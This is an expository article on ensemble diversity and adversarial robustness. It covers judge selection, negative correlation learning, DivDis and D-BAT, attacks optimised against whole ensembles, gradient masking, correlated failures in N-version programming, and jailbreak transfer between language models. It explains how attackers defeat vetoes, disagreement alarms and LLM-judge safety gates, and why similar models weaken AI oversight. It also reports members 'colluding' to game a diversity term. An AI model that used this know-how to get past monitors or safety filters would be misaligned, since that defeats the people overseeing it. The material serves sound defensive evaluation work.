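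More cases reduce the error but don't remove it:

| Labelled cases | Expected lowest $\varphi$ of 66 pairs (true value 0.4) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 |

The winning pair scored low because of accidents in those 100 cases, such as a few hard items on which only one of the two judges happened to slip. A fresh sample won't repeat those accidents, so if the developer measures the chosen pair again on new cases, the result will average about 0.4. With 100 new cases, the standard error is still 0.113, but the estimate is no longer biased low. Turkmen and colleagues' separate 20% of statements serves the same purpose.

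Selection has some value because real pairs differ. In the nine-judge panel, the standard deviation of $\varphi$ across pairs was 0.111, about three times what sampling noise would produce on 1,000 items at a 20% error rate. But with 100 cases, noise would be about as large as the real differences, and roughly half of a pair's apparent advantage would disappear on fresh data.

### Negative correlation learning

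Builders can also train members to differ. Yong Liu and Xin Yao's negative correlation learning, from 1999, trains all the members together and adds a diversity term to each one's loss. For a member with output $f_i$, correct answer $y$ and ensemble average $\bar f$, the loss is

$$\ell_i = (f_i-y)^2 - \lambda\,(f_i-\bar f)^2.$$

The first term pulls the member towards the correct answer, and the second pushes it away from the ensemble average. *A hybrid ensemble method with negative correlation learning for regression* (2021) notes that the members learn separately when $\lambda = 0$.

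In the earlier example, three members answer 8, 12 and 13 when the correct answer is 10, so their average is 11. The table shows the direction and strength of the push on each answer, with the average held fixed during the step.

| | Member at 8 | Member at 12 | Member at 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | +4 | −4 | −6 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | +1 | −3 | −4 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | −2 | −2 | −2 |

With $\lambda = 1$, every member gets the same push, which depends only on the ensemble's error. The member at 8 moves further from the truth because this lowers the average towards 10. The penalty therefore rewards errors that cancel, even when they make an individual member worse.

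Averaging the loss over the members and applying Krogh and Vedelsby's ambiguity decomposition gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \ell_i = (\bar f-y)^2 + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2.$$

Below $\lambda = 1$, the loss rises as members' answers spread out around the same average. At exactly 1, only the average affects the loss, so answers of 9 and 11 give the same loss as answers of −90 and 110. Above 1, members can lower the loss without limit by moving apart, which is why *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) restricts $\lambda$ to between 0 and 1.

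Setting $\lambda$ to 1 amounts to training the ensemble as a single model. Jeffares and colleagues generalised the comparison between joint and independent training to classifiers. For each of eight network designs, they trained ensembles both ways on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Independent training gave higher accuracy for every design, by between 4.2 and 13.6 percentage points. An ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% accuracy when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly.

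Jeffares and colleagues attribute the difference to "learner collusion", in which some members shift their outputs in opposite directions, so the average stays the same while the measured diversity rises. The shifts cancel less well on new inputs, and the ensemble performs worse than it did in training.

The original penalty is also awkward for classification. *Efficient Diversity-Driven Ensemble for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a variant, AdaBoost.NC, that defines the penalty in terms of right and wrong decisions and includes it in the weights of the training examples. For language models, which give a probability to every possible next word, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that members may be able to satisfy the diversity term in degenerate ways. One version of its method therefore applies the term only to each model's most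 likely word.

### Disagreement on unlabelled data

Several different rules can often fit the same labelled data. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can label them correctly by recognising either the animal or the background. Two methods from 2022 try to find both rules by training ensemble members to match the labels but disagree with each other on a separate set of unlabelled inputs, such as pictures of cows in the desert.

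Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis, short for "Diversify and Disambiguate". It trains one network with several output layers, called heads, on the loss

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i) + \lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j) + \lambda_2\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which is zero when the predictions are independent. The third keeps each head's mix of predicted labels close to an expected mix $p(y)$, so that a head can't appear independent by giving every input the same label.

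Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because a head can disagree with another on every input by reversing its answers, while using the same features. If the two labels are equally common, such a pair has one bit of mutual information, as much as a pair that always agrees, so the loss penalises both pairs equally.

The researchers tested the method on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. The labelled set contained only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. The unlabelled set had all four combinations. After training two heads, the researchers obtained labels for 16 of the pictures on which the heads differed most and kept the more accurate head. It scored 82.4% on the worst of the four combinations, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Applying the same selection step to an ordinary ensemble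 gave 36.0%, so the gain came mainly from training the heads to differ. However, the final classifier is a single head, with no second member to outvote or veto it.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate networks one after another with a method they call D-BAT. The first learns normally. The second fits the labelled data too, but its loss also includes, with a weight $\alpha$, an agreement term for each unlabelled input:

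$$A = -\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1)+p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big).$$

Here $p_1(0)$ is the probability that the first network gives to class 0, and so on. If the first network gives class 1 a probability of 0.9, the term is 1.71 when the second also gives it 0.9, 0.69 when the second gives it 0.5, and 0.20 when the second gives it 0.1.

One test of D-BAT used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the classifier must detect tumours at a hospital absent from the labelled data. With unlabelled images from the test hospital, the better of two D-BAT networks was right 93.1% of the time, against 80.3% for standard training. Combining the two networks gave 91.9%, against 80.9% for an ordinary pair. When the unlabelled images came from a different hospital, accuracy fell to 88.8% for the better network and 85.9% for the pair, both still clear improvements over standard training.

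Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, that both methods depend heavily on the unlabelled data. They used images that joined a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck. The digit always matched the vehicle in the labelled data, and they varied how often it did so in the unlabelled data. D-BAT worked best when the digit never matched the vehicle in the unlabelled data, and DivDis when it matched half the time. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from these settings.

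The difference comes from the losses. Suppose the first D-BAT network uses only the digit, and the digit predicts the correct label on half of the unlabelled images. A perfect second network would disagree with the first only on the other half, but D-BAT's loss rewards disagreement on every image and so pushes the second network towards wrong answers. DivDis's loss rewards independent predictions, and the perfect network's predictions would be independent of the first's.

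Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from using more than two members in their tests. But Lee and colleagues found that four heads beat two on most parts of a task built from four images, each of which predicted the label by itself. Extra members may therefore help only when the data contain more explanations to find.

### Inputs outside the data

All of these methods measure or encourage disagreement on particular inputs. Kappa pruning and greedy selection use members' outputs on a selection set, so they can't distinguish two candidates that differ only on other inputs. A fresh sample corrects the selection effect, but one from the same source misses the same kinds of input. The penalty in negative correlation learning applies to the training inputs. DivDis and D-BAT encourage disagreement beyond the labelled data, but only on the unlabelled inputs they are given.

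Members trained to disagree on unlabelled inputs can do so without learning different features. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the unlabelled inputs from the labelled ones is easier than learning a new feature. The second network could then use the same feature as the first and reverse its prediction whenever an input looks like one from the unlabelled set. Larger networks learn such shortcuts more easily, which is one reason the best weight on the agreement term varied from 1 down to one millionth, the value for Camelyon17.

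They also tried searching near each training example for a point where the networks disagree, instead of using a separate unlabelled set. This worked for points on a plane but not for deep networks on complex inputs. Such networks are so sensitive to small changes that it is almost always easy to find a nearby input on which they disagree. Requiring this disagreement therefore does little to make the second network learn anything new.

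An attacker looks for inputs on which the members agree and are wrong. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and leaving each unchanged or moving it one step up or down produces about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ nearby pictures, too many to train on. Training on some pictures also affects a network's answers on similar ones, but not reliably, which is why adversarial examples exist. Suppose one network is trained to recognise birds and another to recognise backgrounds. They will give different answers for a duck in a forest, as intended, but nothing in their training prevents both from misclassifying a slightly altered picture of a duck on a lake.

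## How does an attacker optimise an input against a whole ensemble?

An attacker who wants an altered picture of a duck that fools both networks needs a measure of how close the current picture is to succeeding. For a single classifier, one such measure is the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. It is positive while the classifier is right and negative once it is wrong. In projected gradient descent, an attacker with full knowledge repeatedly uses the gradient to move the picture a small step in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. If a step leaves the perturbation budget, the attacker moves the picture back to the nearest allowed one.

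The attacker searches for an input that raises or lowers a quantity called the loss function. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice of loss function the key component of any adaptive attack. Against an ensemble, the right choice depends on the aggregation rule.

### What each aggregation rule requires

Take $k$ members and two possible labels, and let $m_i(x')$ be member $i$'s margin on the altered input $x'$. For the lowest-score rule, let $s_i(x')$ be the score that member $i$ gives. The attacker succeeds under these conditions:

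| Aggregation rule | Condition for success |
|---|---|
| Averaging | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i m_i(x') < 0$ |
| Majority vote | $m_i(x') < 0$ for more than half the members |
| Veto by any member | $m_i(x') < 0$ for every member |
| Lowest score | $\min_i s_i(x')$ is above the attacker's target |
| Alarm on disagreement | The combined answer is wrong, and no two members' outputs differ by more than the threshold |

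Under a majority vote, the attacker can choose which members to fool and will look for the easiest majority. An ensemble of 5 has 10 possible majorities of three, and an ensemble of 21 has 352,716 majorities of eleven. With more than two labels, the fooled members must also agree on a wrong label, or at least split their votes so that the correct label doesn't win.

Under a veto, the attacker must fool every member. The alarm rule adds a further limit, because an input that fools one member far more thoroughly than the others sets off the alarm. The attacker can stay within this limit by imitating a natural input from the wrong class, which all the members would probably classify alike. Tramèr and colleagues found that matching the internal features of such an input defeats many detectors of adversarial examples.

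### One loss for several members

Attackers usually combine the members into a single loss. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, describe three simple ways to do so, which average the members' probabilities, their raw scores or their individual losses. An average suits an averaging ensemble, but it can mislead an attacker who faces a different rule. Compare two altered inputs:

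| | Margins of the three members | Average margin | Sum of the positive margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | −5, 1, 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Input B | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

A search that lowers the average margin prefers A, although two of the three members still classify it correctly. Input B fools all three. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, therefore use a loss that counts only positive margins,

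$$f(x') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \max\big(m_i(x'),\,0\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the weight on member $i$. Once a member is wrong, it contributes nothing to the loss or its gradient, so the search concentrates on the members that are still right.

Perdomo and Singer tested this on five linear classifiers that distinguished handwritten zeros, ones and twos. Each classifier used a random quarter of the pixels, so they had few pixels in common. The best attack on any one classifier did not fool the other four. An attack on their average fooled all five on 45% of the images. Perdomo and Singer also computed the exact best perturbation for each image under the same size limit, and this fooled all five on 70%.

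They found a similar gap for five image-recognition networks with different architectures. Gradient descent on the combined loss fooled all five on 64 of 100 photographs, compared with 45 for an attack on the average. The two attacks also used different optimisers, so the choice of loss may not explain the whole gap. If the defender picks one member at random for each input, an attacker can do better by randomising the perturbation too, but under a veto a single input has to fool every member.

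Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. Average probability is not a consistent loss for a majority vote, but they used it to defeat a three-member vote almost completely, so an inconsistent loss can sometimes work. Changing the members' weights doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues call equal weighting suboptimal, but their benchmark only weakly supports this. The four adaptive methods they recommend had average success rates of 59.7% to 67.1%, against 66.8% for equal weights. Most of the targets in that benchmark were models that the attacker had not optimised against.

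Perdomo and Singer prove that finding a perturbation with a specified weighted total of errors is NP-complete for linear members, so no known method is efficient on every case once the number of members can grow. But if some allowed perturbation fools all the linear members, gradient descent on the combined loss efficiently comes arbitrarily close to one. The inputs that fool every linear two-class member form a single convex region, so the search does not get stuck partway. When any member can veto, the attacker must fool all of them, so fewer inputs succeed than under a majority vote, but the search is simpler if the members are linear.

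### Members without gradients

Some members offer no gradient to follow. The rule layer in Yang's study of agent gates either matches one of its text patterns or doesn't, so a small change to an action usually has no effect on the result. Such a member enters the problem as a constraint on the inputs that the attacker can use:

$$\min_{x'} f(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad r(x') = \text{pass}, \quad d(x,x') \le \varepsilon.$$

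Here $f$ represents the members that have gradients, $r$ is the rule layer, and the last condition is the perturbation budget. A rule layer that blocks different inputs from the other members shrinks the set of inputs the attacker can use. It also has no gradient to indicate which direction to move the input in.

One way to include a constraint in a gradient search is to add a penalty to the loss for breaking it, then adjust the penalty's weight until the search satisfies both the attack's goal and the constraint. Attackers can also approximate a component that gives no useful gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) run the real component to compute the output, but use a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. If the component is a filter that only cleans up an image slightly, the substitute can simply return the image unchanged.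 The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. When they used the substitute to compute the output as well, the attack worked much less well or failed completely.

If no good substitute exists, the attacker can use a query-based search instead. Tramèr and colleagues report that this sometimes succeeds on losses that are hard to differentiate, even for an attacker with full access to the model.

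### Blind and directed search

Suppose two members each fail on 1% of candidate inputs. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 of candidates, or 1 in 10,000. If their error correlation is 0.43, as it was for Yang's Haiku and Opus judges, the formula for joint failure gives

$$0.01^2 + 0.43 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.00436,$$

or about 1 in 230. An attacker who draws candidates at random needs 100 attempts on average to get past one member, 230 to get past the correlated pair and 10,000 to get past the independent pair. Independence therefore greatly slows down a blind search.

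An attacker who sees each member's margin can direct the search instead of drawing candidates at random, making progress on one member before beating the others. The work for different members then adds up instead of multiplying, provided that a change that helps against one member doesn't undo the progress against another. A lock with two dials of 100 positions each shows the difference. Someone who learns only whether the lock opens may have to try 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at its correct position, they can set one dial and then the other in at most 200 tries.

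Gradients provide even more information than the clicks. For a small colour picture, one forward and one backward pass through a network give the effect of changing each of its 3,072 colour values. Five networks of the same size take about five times as much computation per step as one.

### A case that can be solved exactly

For linear classifiers, it's possible to calculate how much further an attacker has to move the input to fool every member. Let each member have a weight vector $w_i$ of length 1, and let the input lie at the same distance $m$ on the correct side of every member's boundary. Let $c$ be the cosine between any two weight vectors. For linear members these vectors are the gradients of the margins, so $c$ measures their gradient alignment. A perturbation $v$ reaches all $k$ boundaries if

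$$w_i \cdot v \le -m \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Adding up the $k$ conditions gives $\left(\sum_i w_i\right)\cdot v \le -km$. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

$$\|v\| \ge \frac{km}{\left\|\sum_i w_i\right\|}.$$

The squared length of $\sum_i w_i$ contains $k$ terms equal to 1 and $k(k-1)$ terms equal to $c$, so it is $k\big(1+(k-1)c\big)$. Substituting this gives

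$$\|v\| \ge m\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}.$$

The attacker can achieve this minimum by moving the input in the direction opposite to the sum of the weight vectors, which reaches all the boundaries at once. An arbitrarily small further step makes every member misclassify the input.

The expression under the root is the formula for the effective number of judges, with the gradient cosine in place of the error correlation. The table gives the smallest joint perturbation as a multiple of $m$, the distance needed to fool one member.

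| Members | $c = 0$ | $c = 0.1$ | $c = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.35 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.89 | 1.29 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 2.63 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 3.03 | 1.41 |

With $c = 0.5$, the distance can't exceed 1.42$m$, however many members the ensemble has. With $c = 0$, five members that each fail on 1% of random inputs would multiply a blind attacker's work by 100 million compared with a single member, if their failures were also independent. But an attacker who can follow gradients needs a perturbation only 2.24 times as large as for a single member. Moving towards one member's boundary doesn't change any other member's margin here, so the attacker can deal with the members separately.

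Whether a factor of 2.24 matters depends on the budget. For He and colleagues' undefended classifier, it would raise the average distance from 0.214 to 0.48. Spread evenly over 3,072 colour values, a distance of 0.48 changes each value by about two steps on the usual 255-step scale, which a person would probably not notice.

By the same calculation, when the members have equal margins, fooling their average takes exactly as large a perturbation as fooling all of them. Fooling a majority of three out of five takes a perturbation of 1.73$m$ at $c = 0$ and 1.22$m$ at $c = 0.5$. With five members, replacing the majority vote with a veto increases the required perturbation by at most 29% when $c$ is not negative.

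### What the linear case leaves out

In practice, members have unequal margins. If their weight vectors are at right angles, the joint distance is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. Four members with a margin of 1 and one with a margin of 5 give a joint distance of 5.39, only 8% more than the strongest member alone.

The result also depends on the budget's distance measure. The calculation above uses Euclidean distance, but many image attacks limit the change to each colour value separately. Suppose five linear members use five separate parts of a picture. Their weight vectors are at right angles, so fooling all five takes 2.24 times the Euclidean distance needed to fool one. But under a limit on each colour value, the attacker can alter all five parts at once, and needs no larger budget for the whole ensemble than for its hardest member. Members that use different features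 may therefore offer no extra protection under this kind of budget.

Neural networks are not linear, so their gradients change as the input moves. Two networks may have unrelated gradients at the original picture and similar ones a short distance away, or the reverse, so the formula does not give a guaranteed minimum for them. A negative cosine would make a joint attack harder, and impossible if the two members were linear and exactly opposed. But two such members would also disagree on most ordinary inputs, so at least one would be a poor classifier.

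Gradient cosine also differs from error correlation, because it describes the effect of small changes to one input. Two members can make unrelated mistakes on a test sample and still have similar gradients. For jailbreaks, distance matters less than whether any useful wording gets past every filter.

### Gradient masking

A gradient search can fail even when a successful input exists. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients don't lead an attacker to nearby adversarial examples. The model then looks robust under test without being so. Athalye and colleagues found gradients that the defence's design had made unhelpful in seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference, and defeated six of them completely and one partially. They describe three causes:

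- *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, because a component is not differentiable or the calculation is numerically unstable.
- *Stochastic gradients* vary from run to run because the defence uses random choices. Attackers respond by averaging the gradient over many runs.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* become too small or too large to use after a very long chain of computations.

The aggregation rule can cause masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) studies a defence that feeds noisy copies of an image at different resolutions to one network and combines predictions from several of its layers. The aggregation rule rescales the layers' scores, sorts them for each label and keeps the third highest. The researchers optimised inputs against a plain average of the layers, which is easier to search,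 then tested them on the real defence. The table shows accuracy on 100 small photographs, with a limit of 8/255 on the change to each colour value.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | 61.8% |
| Gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, optimised against a plain average | 32.6% |
| With gradients also averaged over the defence's randomness | 27.5% |
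| With further tuning and a different loss | 11.3% |

The defence was the same in every row, so about 50 of the 61.8 points it kept against AutoAttack came from the weakness of the attack. The defence's designers had also pointed out that unlimited attacks produced recognisable images of the target class, as they often do for robust models. Zhang and colleagues' results show that a model with very little robustness can also have this property.

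Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- A single large step succeeds more often than many small ones.
- Attacks without access to gradients do better than attacks that use them.
- Accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker can change the input without limit.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

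Researchers can publish results that show these signs without recognising them. Tramèr and colleagues examined an ensemble whose reported accuracy was still nearly 40% when attackers could change every colour value by half its range. An attacker with that budget can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so a classifier that gives the grey picture one label can't be right on more than 10% of images from ten equally common classes. The defence's designers had taken the falling accuracy as evidence against masking. The problem also appears in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), where one iterative attack left a classifier with 16% accuracy even though the attack could change every pixel completely.

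Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such checks into automatic tests. One test samples 100 points very close to the input and warns if the loss there differs by 10% or more on average, which suggests the gradient is too noisy to follow. Another warns if the best loss found is still improving by at least 1% of its total range over the last ten steps. That test flagged every input in the original evaluation of an ensemble trained for diversity. The ensemble's accuracy fell from 48% to 0% when the attack ran for 100 steps instead of 10. A third test checks for successful inputs that the attack found and then discarded, a fault the researchers found in four widely used software libraries.

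Pintor and colleagues also checked six published models reputed to be robust. Attacks with no limit on the perturbation failed on two to five of ten sampled inputs for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth. The reported accuracies may therefore be too high, although the tests don't show by how much. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring the degree of masking, since a yes-or-no test can't compare it across models.

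Passing all these tests doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a different attack might still succeed. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that high accuracy under a standard set of attacks may come from either a strong defence or a weak attack. They instead use many attacks to search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each input, and plot accuracy against the perturbation budget. This gives a better estimate, but the true minimum may still be smaller than any perturbation the attacks found.

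Attacks can contain errors too. A bug in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit, which made the defence look weaker than it was. One of the defence's designers found it. For the corrected version, Zhang's team saved the altered images and used a separate program to check them against the original defence.

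## Why do different models fail on the same optimised inputs?

Separately built models often fail on the same inputs, though there is no obvious reason why they should. Software engineers found the same problem in ordinary computer programs in the 1980s, and the mathematics they developed for it also applies to classifiers.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming is an ensemble method for ordinary software. Several programmers separately write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and a majority vote decides the output. According to Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, and people are experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

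Multi-version programming should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and checked the results against a 28th version that had already gone through several million tests.

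The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and only four failed more than once per thousand tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. Eight versions failed together on two of the tests.

The programmers tended to make mistakes on the same parts of the problem. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. That mistake made one version fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and the first version also failed all 37 of those tests. Attending the same university doesn't explain the overlap, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities.

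The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation suggests, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

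### Some inputs are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never communicate. They considered a large population of programs that people might have written, and defined $\theta(x)$ as the share of them that fail on input $x$. For classifiers, the population might be all the networks that one training procedure could produce from different random starts.

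If someone draws two members at random, each fails on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)$. The draws are independent, so both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

If two members failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be $(E[\theta])^2$, the square of the average failure rate. The actual probability exceeds this by the variance of the failure rate across inputs, which is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. Even members built entirely separately therefore fail together more often than independence predicts. Kuncheva and Whitaker's difficulty measure estimates the same variance from a finite ensemble.

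Knight and Leveson's figures fit this account. Averaged over the 351 possible pairs, two versions failed together on about 13 tests per million, compared with the 0.36 expected if their failures were independent. Most inputs were easy for every version, but a few were hard for many of them.

For $k$ members, the probability that all of them fail is $E[\theta^k]$. Take a population of classifiers that are wrong on 10% of inputs on average. Let 5% of them be wrong on each of the easiest 88% of inputs, 40% on each of the next 10%, and 80% on each of the hardest 2%. Two random members then fail together with probability

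$$0.88 \times 0.05^2 + 0.10 \times 0.4^2 + 0.02 \times 0.8^2 = 0.031,$$

about three times the 0.01 that independence predicts. The gap widens as the ensemble grows.

| Members | All fail, if failures were independent | All fail on a random input | All fail on one of the hardest inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.1% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.2% | 11% |

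An attacker can choose to submit only the hardest inputs, so the last column applies to attacks. Extra members still help under a veto, but the attacker can try again. If results on different hard inputs were independent, an attacker who made 20 attempts against ten members would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. A majority vote of three fails on 90% of these inputs, which is worse than a single member, because most members are wrong on them.

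Even these inputs occur in ordinary use, but a search can also reach inputs that never do. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent if and only if $\theta$ is constant except on a set of inputs with probability zero in use. On that set $\theta$ can take any value, including 1, so an ensemble could meet the condition for independence while all its models fail on every input in the set. Adversarially altered pictures come close to being such a set, because a camera would almost never produce the exact perturbation that a gradient search finds.

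Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to members built by different methods. If one method has difficulty $\theta_A(x)$ and the other $\theta_B(x)$, the joint failure rate is

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

The covariance can be zero or negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. That may be why Yang's rule layer combined much better with the language-model judges than the judges did with each other. But a covariance near zero, like a $\varphi$ near zero, doesn't rule out rare inputs that are hard for both.

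### Transfer between image classifiers

Calling an input difficult does not explain why a picture that looks normal to a person should be hard for many networks at once. Research on transfer, where an input optimised against one model also fools another, offers some answers. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* that pictures altered to fool one network often fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data.

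For linear classifiers, transfer depends on how closely the members' gradients align. If the cosine between two members' gradients is $c$, moving an input a distance $d$ against the first member lowers the second member's margin by $cd$. If both margins are $m$, the second member fails once $d$ exceeds $m/c$, which is $2m$ for $c = 0.5$ and $10m$ for $c = 0.1$. An attacker who optimises against both members at once needs to move the input only $1.15m$ in the first case and $1.35m$ in the second. Poor transfer between two members is therefore weak evidence that a joint attack on them will fail.

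In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found that successful perturbations against real networks filled a space of about 25 dimensions, and that different models shared a significant part of it. The models' decision boundaries also lay close together in most directions, including ones that no attacker would choose. But transfer is not inevitable, since attacks on a linear classifier failed against a quadratic one on specially constructed data.

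In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues suggested a reason for the overlap. They altered small photographs until a network gave each one a particular wrong label, then relabelled the photographs to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures classified about 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

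The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the class, even though people don't notice them and a tiny change can reverse them. Any network trained on similar data can improve its predictions by using those patterns, whatever its random starting weights, so the same alteration can mislead many networks. Consistent with this, the network designs that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also the most vulnerable to transferred attacks.

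This explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed some that did not transfer between networks and from which a new network learned nothing useful. Some failures are therefore particular to one network. An attacker facing an ensemble would look for failures that its members share, so some training methods try to stop the members from learning the same fragile patterns.

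Early studies used simpler attacks, and the benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows how much the choice of attack affects the results. They altered 1,000 photographs using only ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and then tested them on VGG-16, which is also convolutional, and on Swin and ViT, which are transformers and process an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives the share of altered photographs that each network misclassified.

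| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (repeated gradient steps) | 99.6% | 36.5% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM (the same, with momentum) | 99.9% | 57.9% | 28.1% | 14.5% |
| MEF (seeks points whose neighbours also fool the network) | 99.3% | 95.3% | 88.3% | 68.4% |
| OPS (random perturbations and transformations during the search) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 96.3% | 90.6% |

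The results of the last attack suggest that most of the apparent separation between the weaknesses of ResNet-50 and ViT came from the first attack's method. With the first attack alone, those weaknesses looked almost entirely separate. Wang and colleagues explain that plain gradient steps overfit to the network under attack, just as a model can overfit to its training data. Attacks that average over many nearby or transformed pictures are more likely to find changes that also work on other networks.

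These are success rates for one target at a time, but they also put a lower limit on joint failure. The benchmark had eight networks with standard training, including ResNet-50. For OPS, the shares of altered pictures that each network still classified correctly add up to 24.8%. So at least 75.2% of the pictures fooled all eight, and more if any two networks were right on the same picture. A veto by these eight networks would have stopped at most a quarter of the attacks, even though their designs varied and the attacker had used only one of them.

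The attacks could change each colour value by up to 16/255, which is fairly large, and any wrong label counted as a success. Making the networks agree on a chosen wrong label is harder. L2T, the targeted attack with the best average result, succeeded every time on ResNet-50, but only 84.3% of the time on Swin and 41.5% on ViT. An alarm that triggers when members disagree could therefore catch attacks that a veto by the same members would miss, unless the attacker also optimises against the alarm.

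### Shared errors in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues) found that when two language models both got a question wrong on one public leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models are, correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It found that models' mistakes have become more similar as the models have become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour answers from models similar to themselves.

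Neither study used inputs designed to cause errors. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested jailbreaks on 20 openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from half a billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers combined 33 known jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers from each model to every resulting prompt. A language-model judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. A jailbreak's strength on a model is its average score there, and it succeeds if the best of the ten answers scores at least 0.5.

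They measured how similar the models were on 10,000 harmless prompts. For each model and prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest internal representations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. Two models are similar if their sets of neighbours overlap heavily.

Among the 380 source-and-target pairs, no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. In such pairs, a jailbreak's strength on one model was a good predictor of its success on the other. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so a low similarity score does not show that two models have separate weaknesses.

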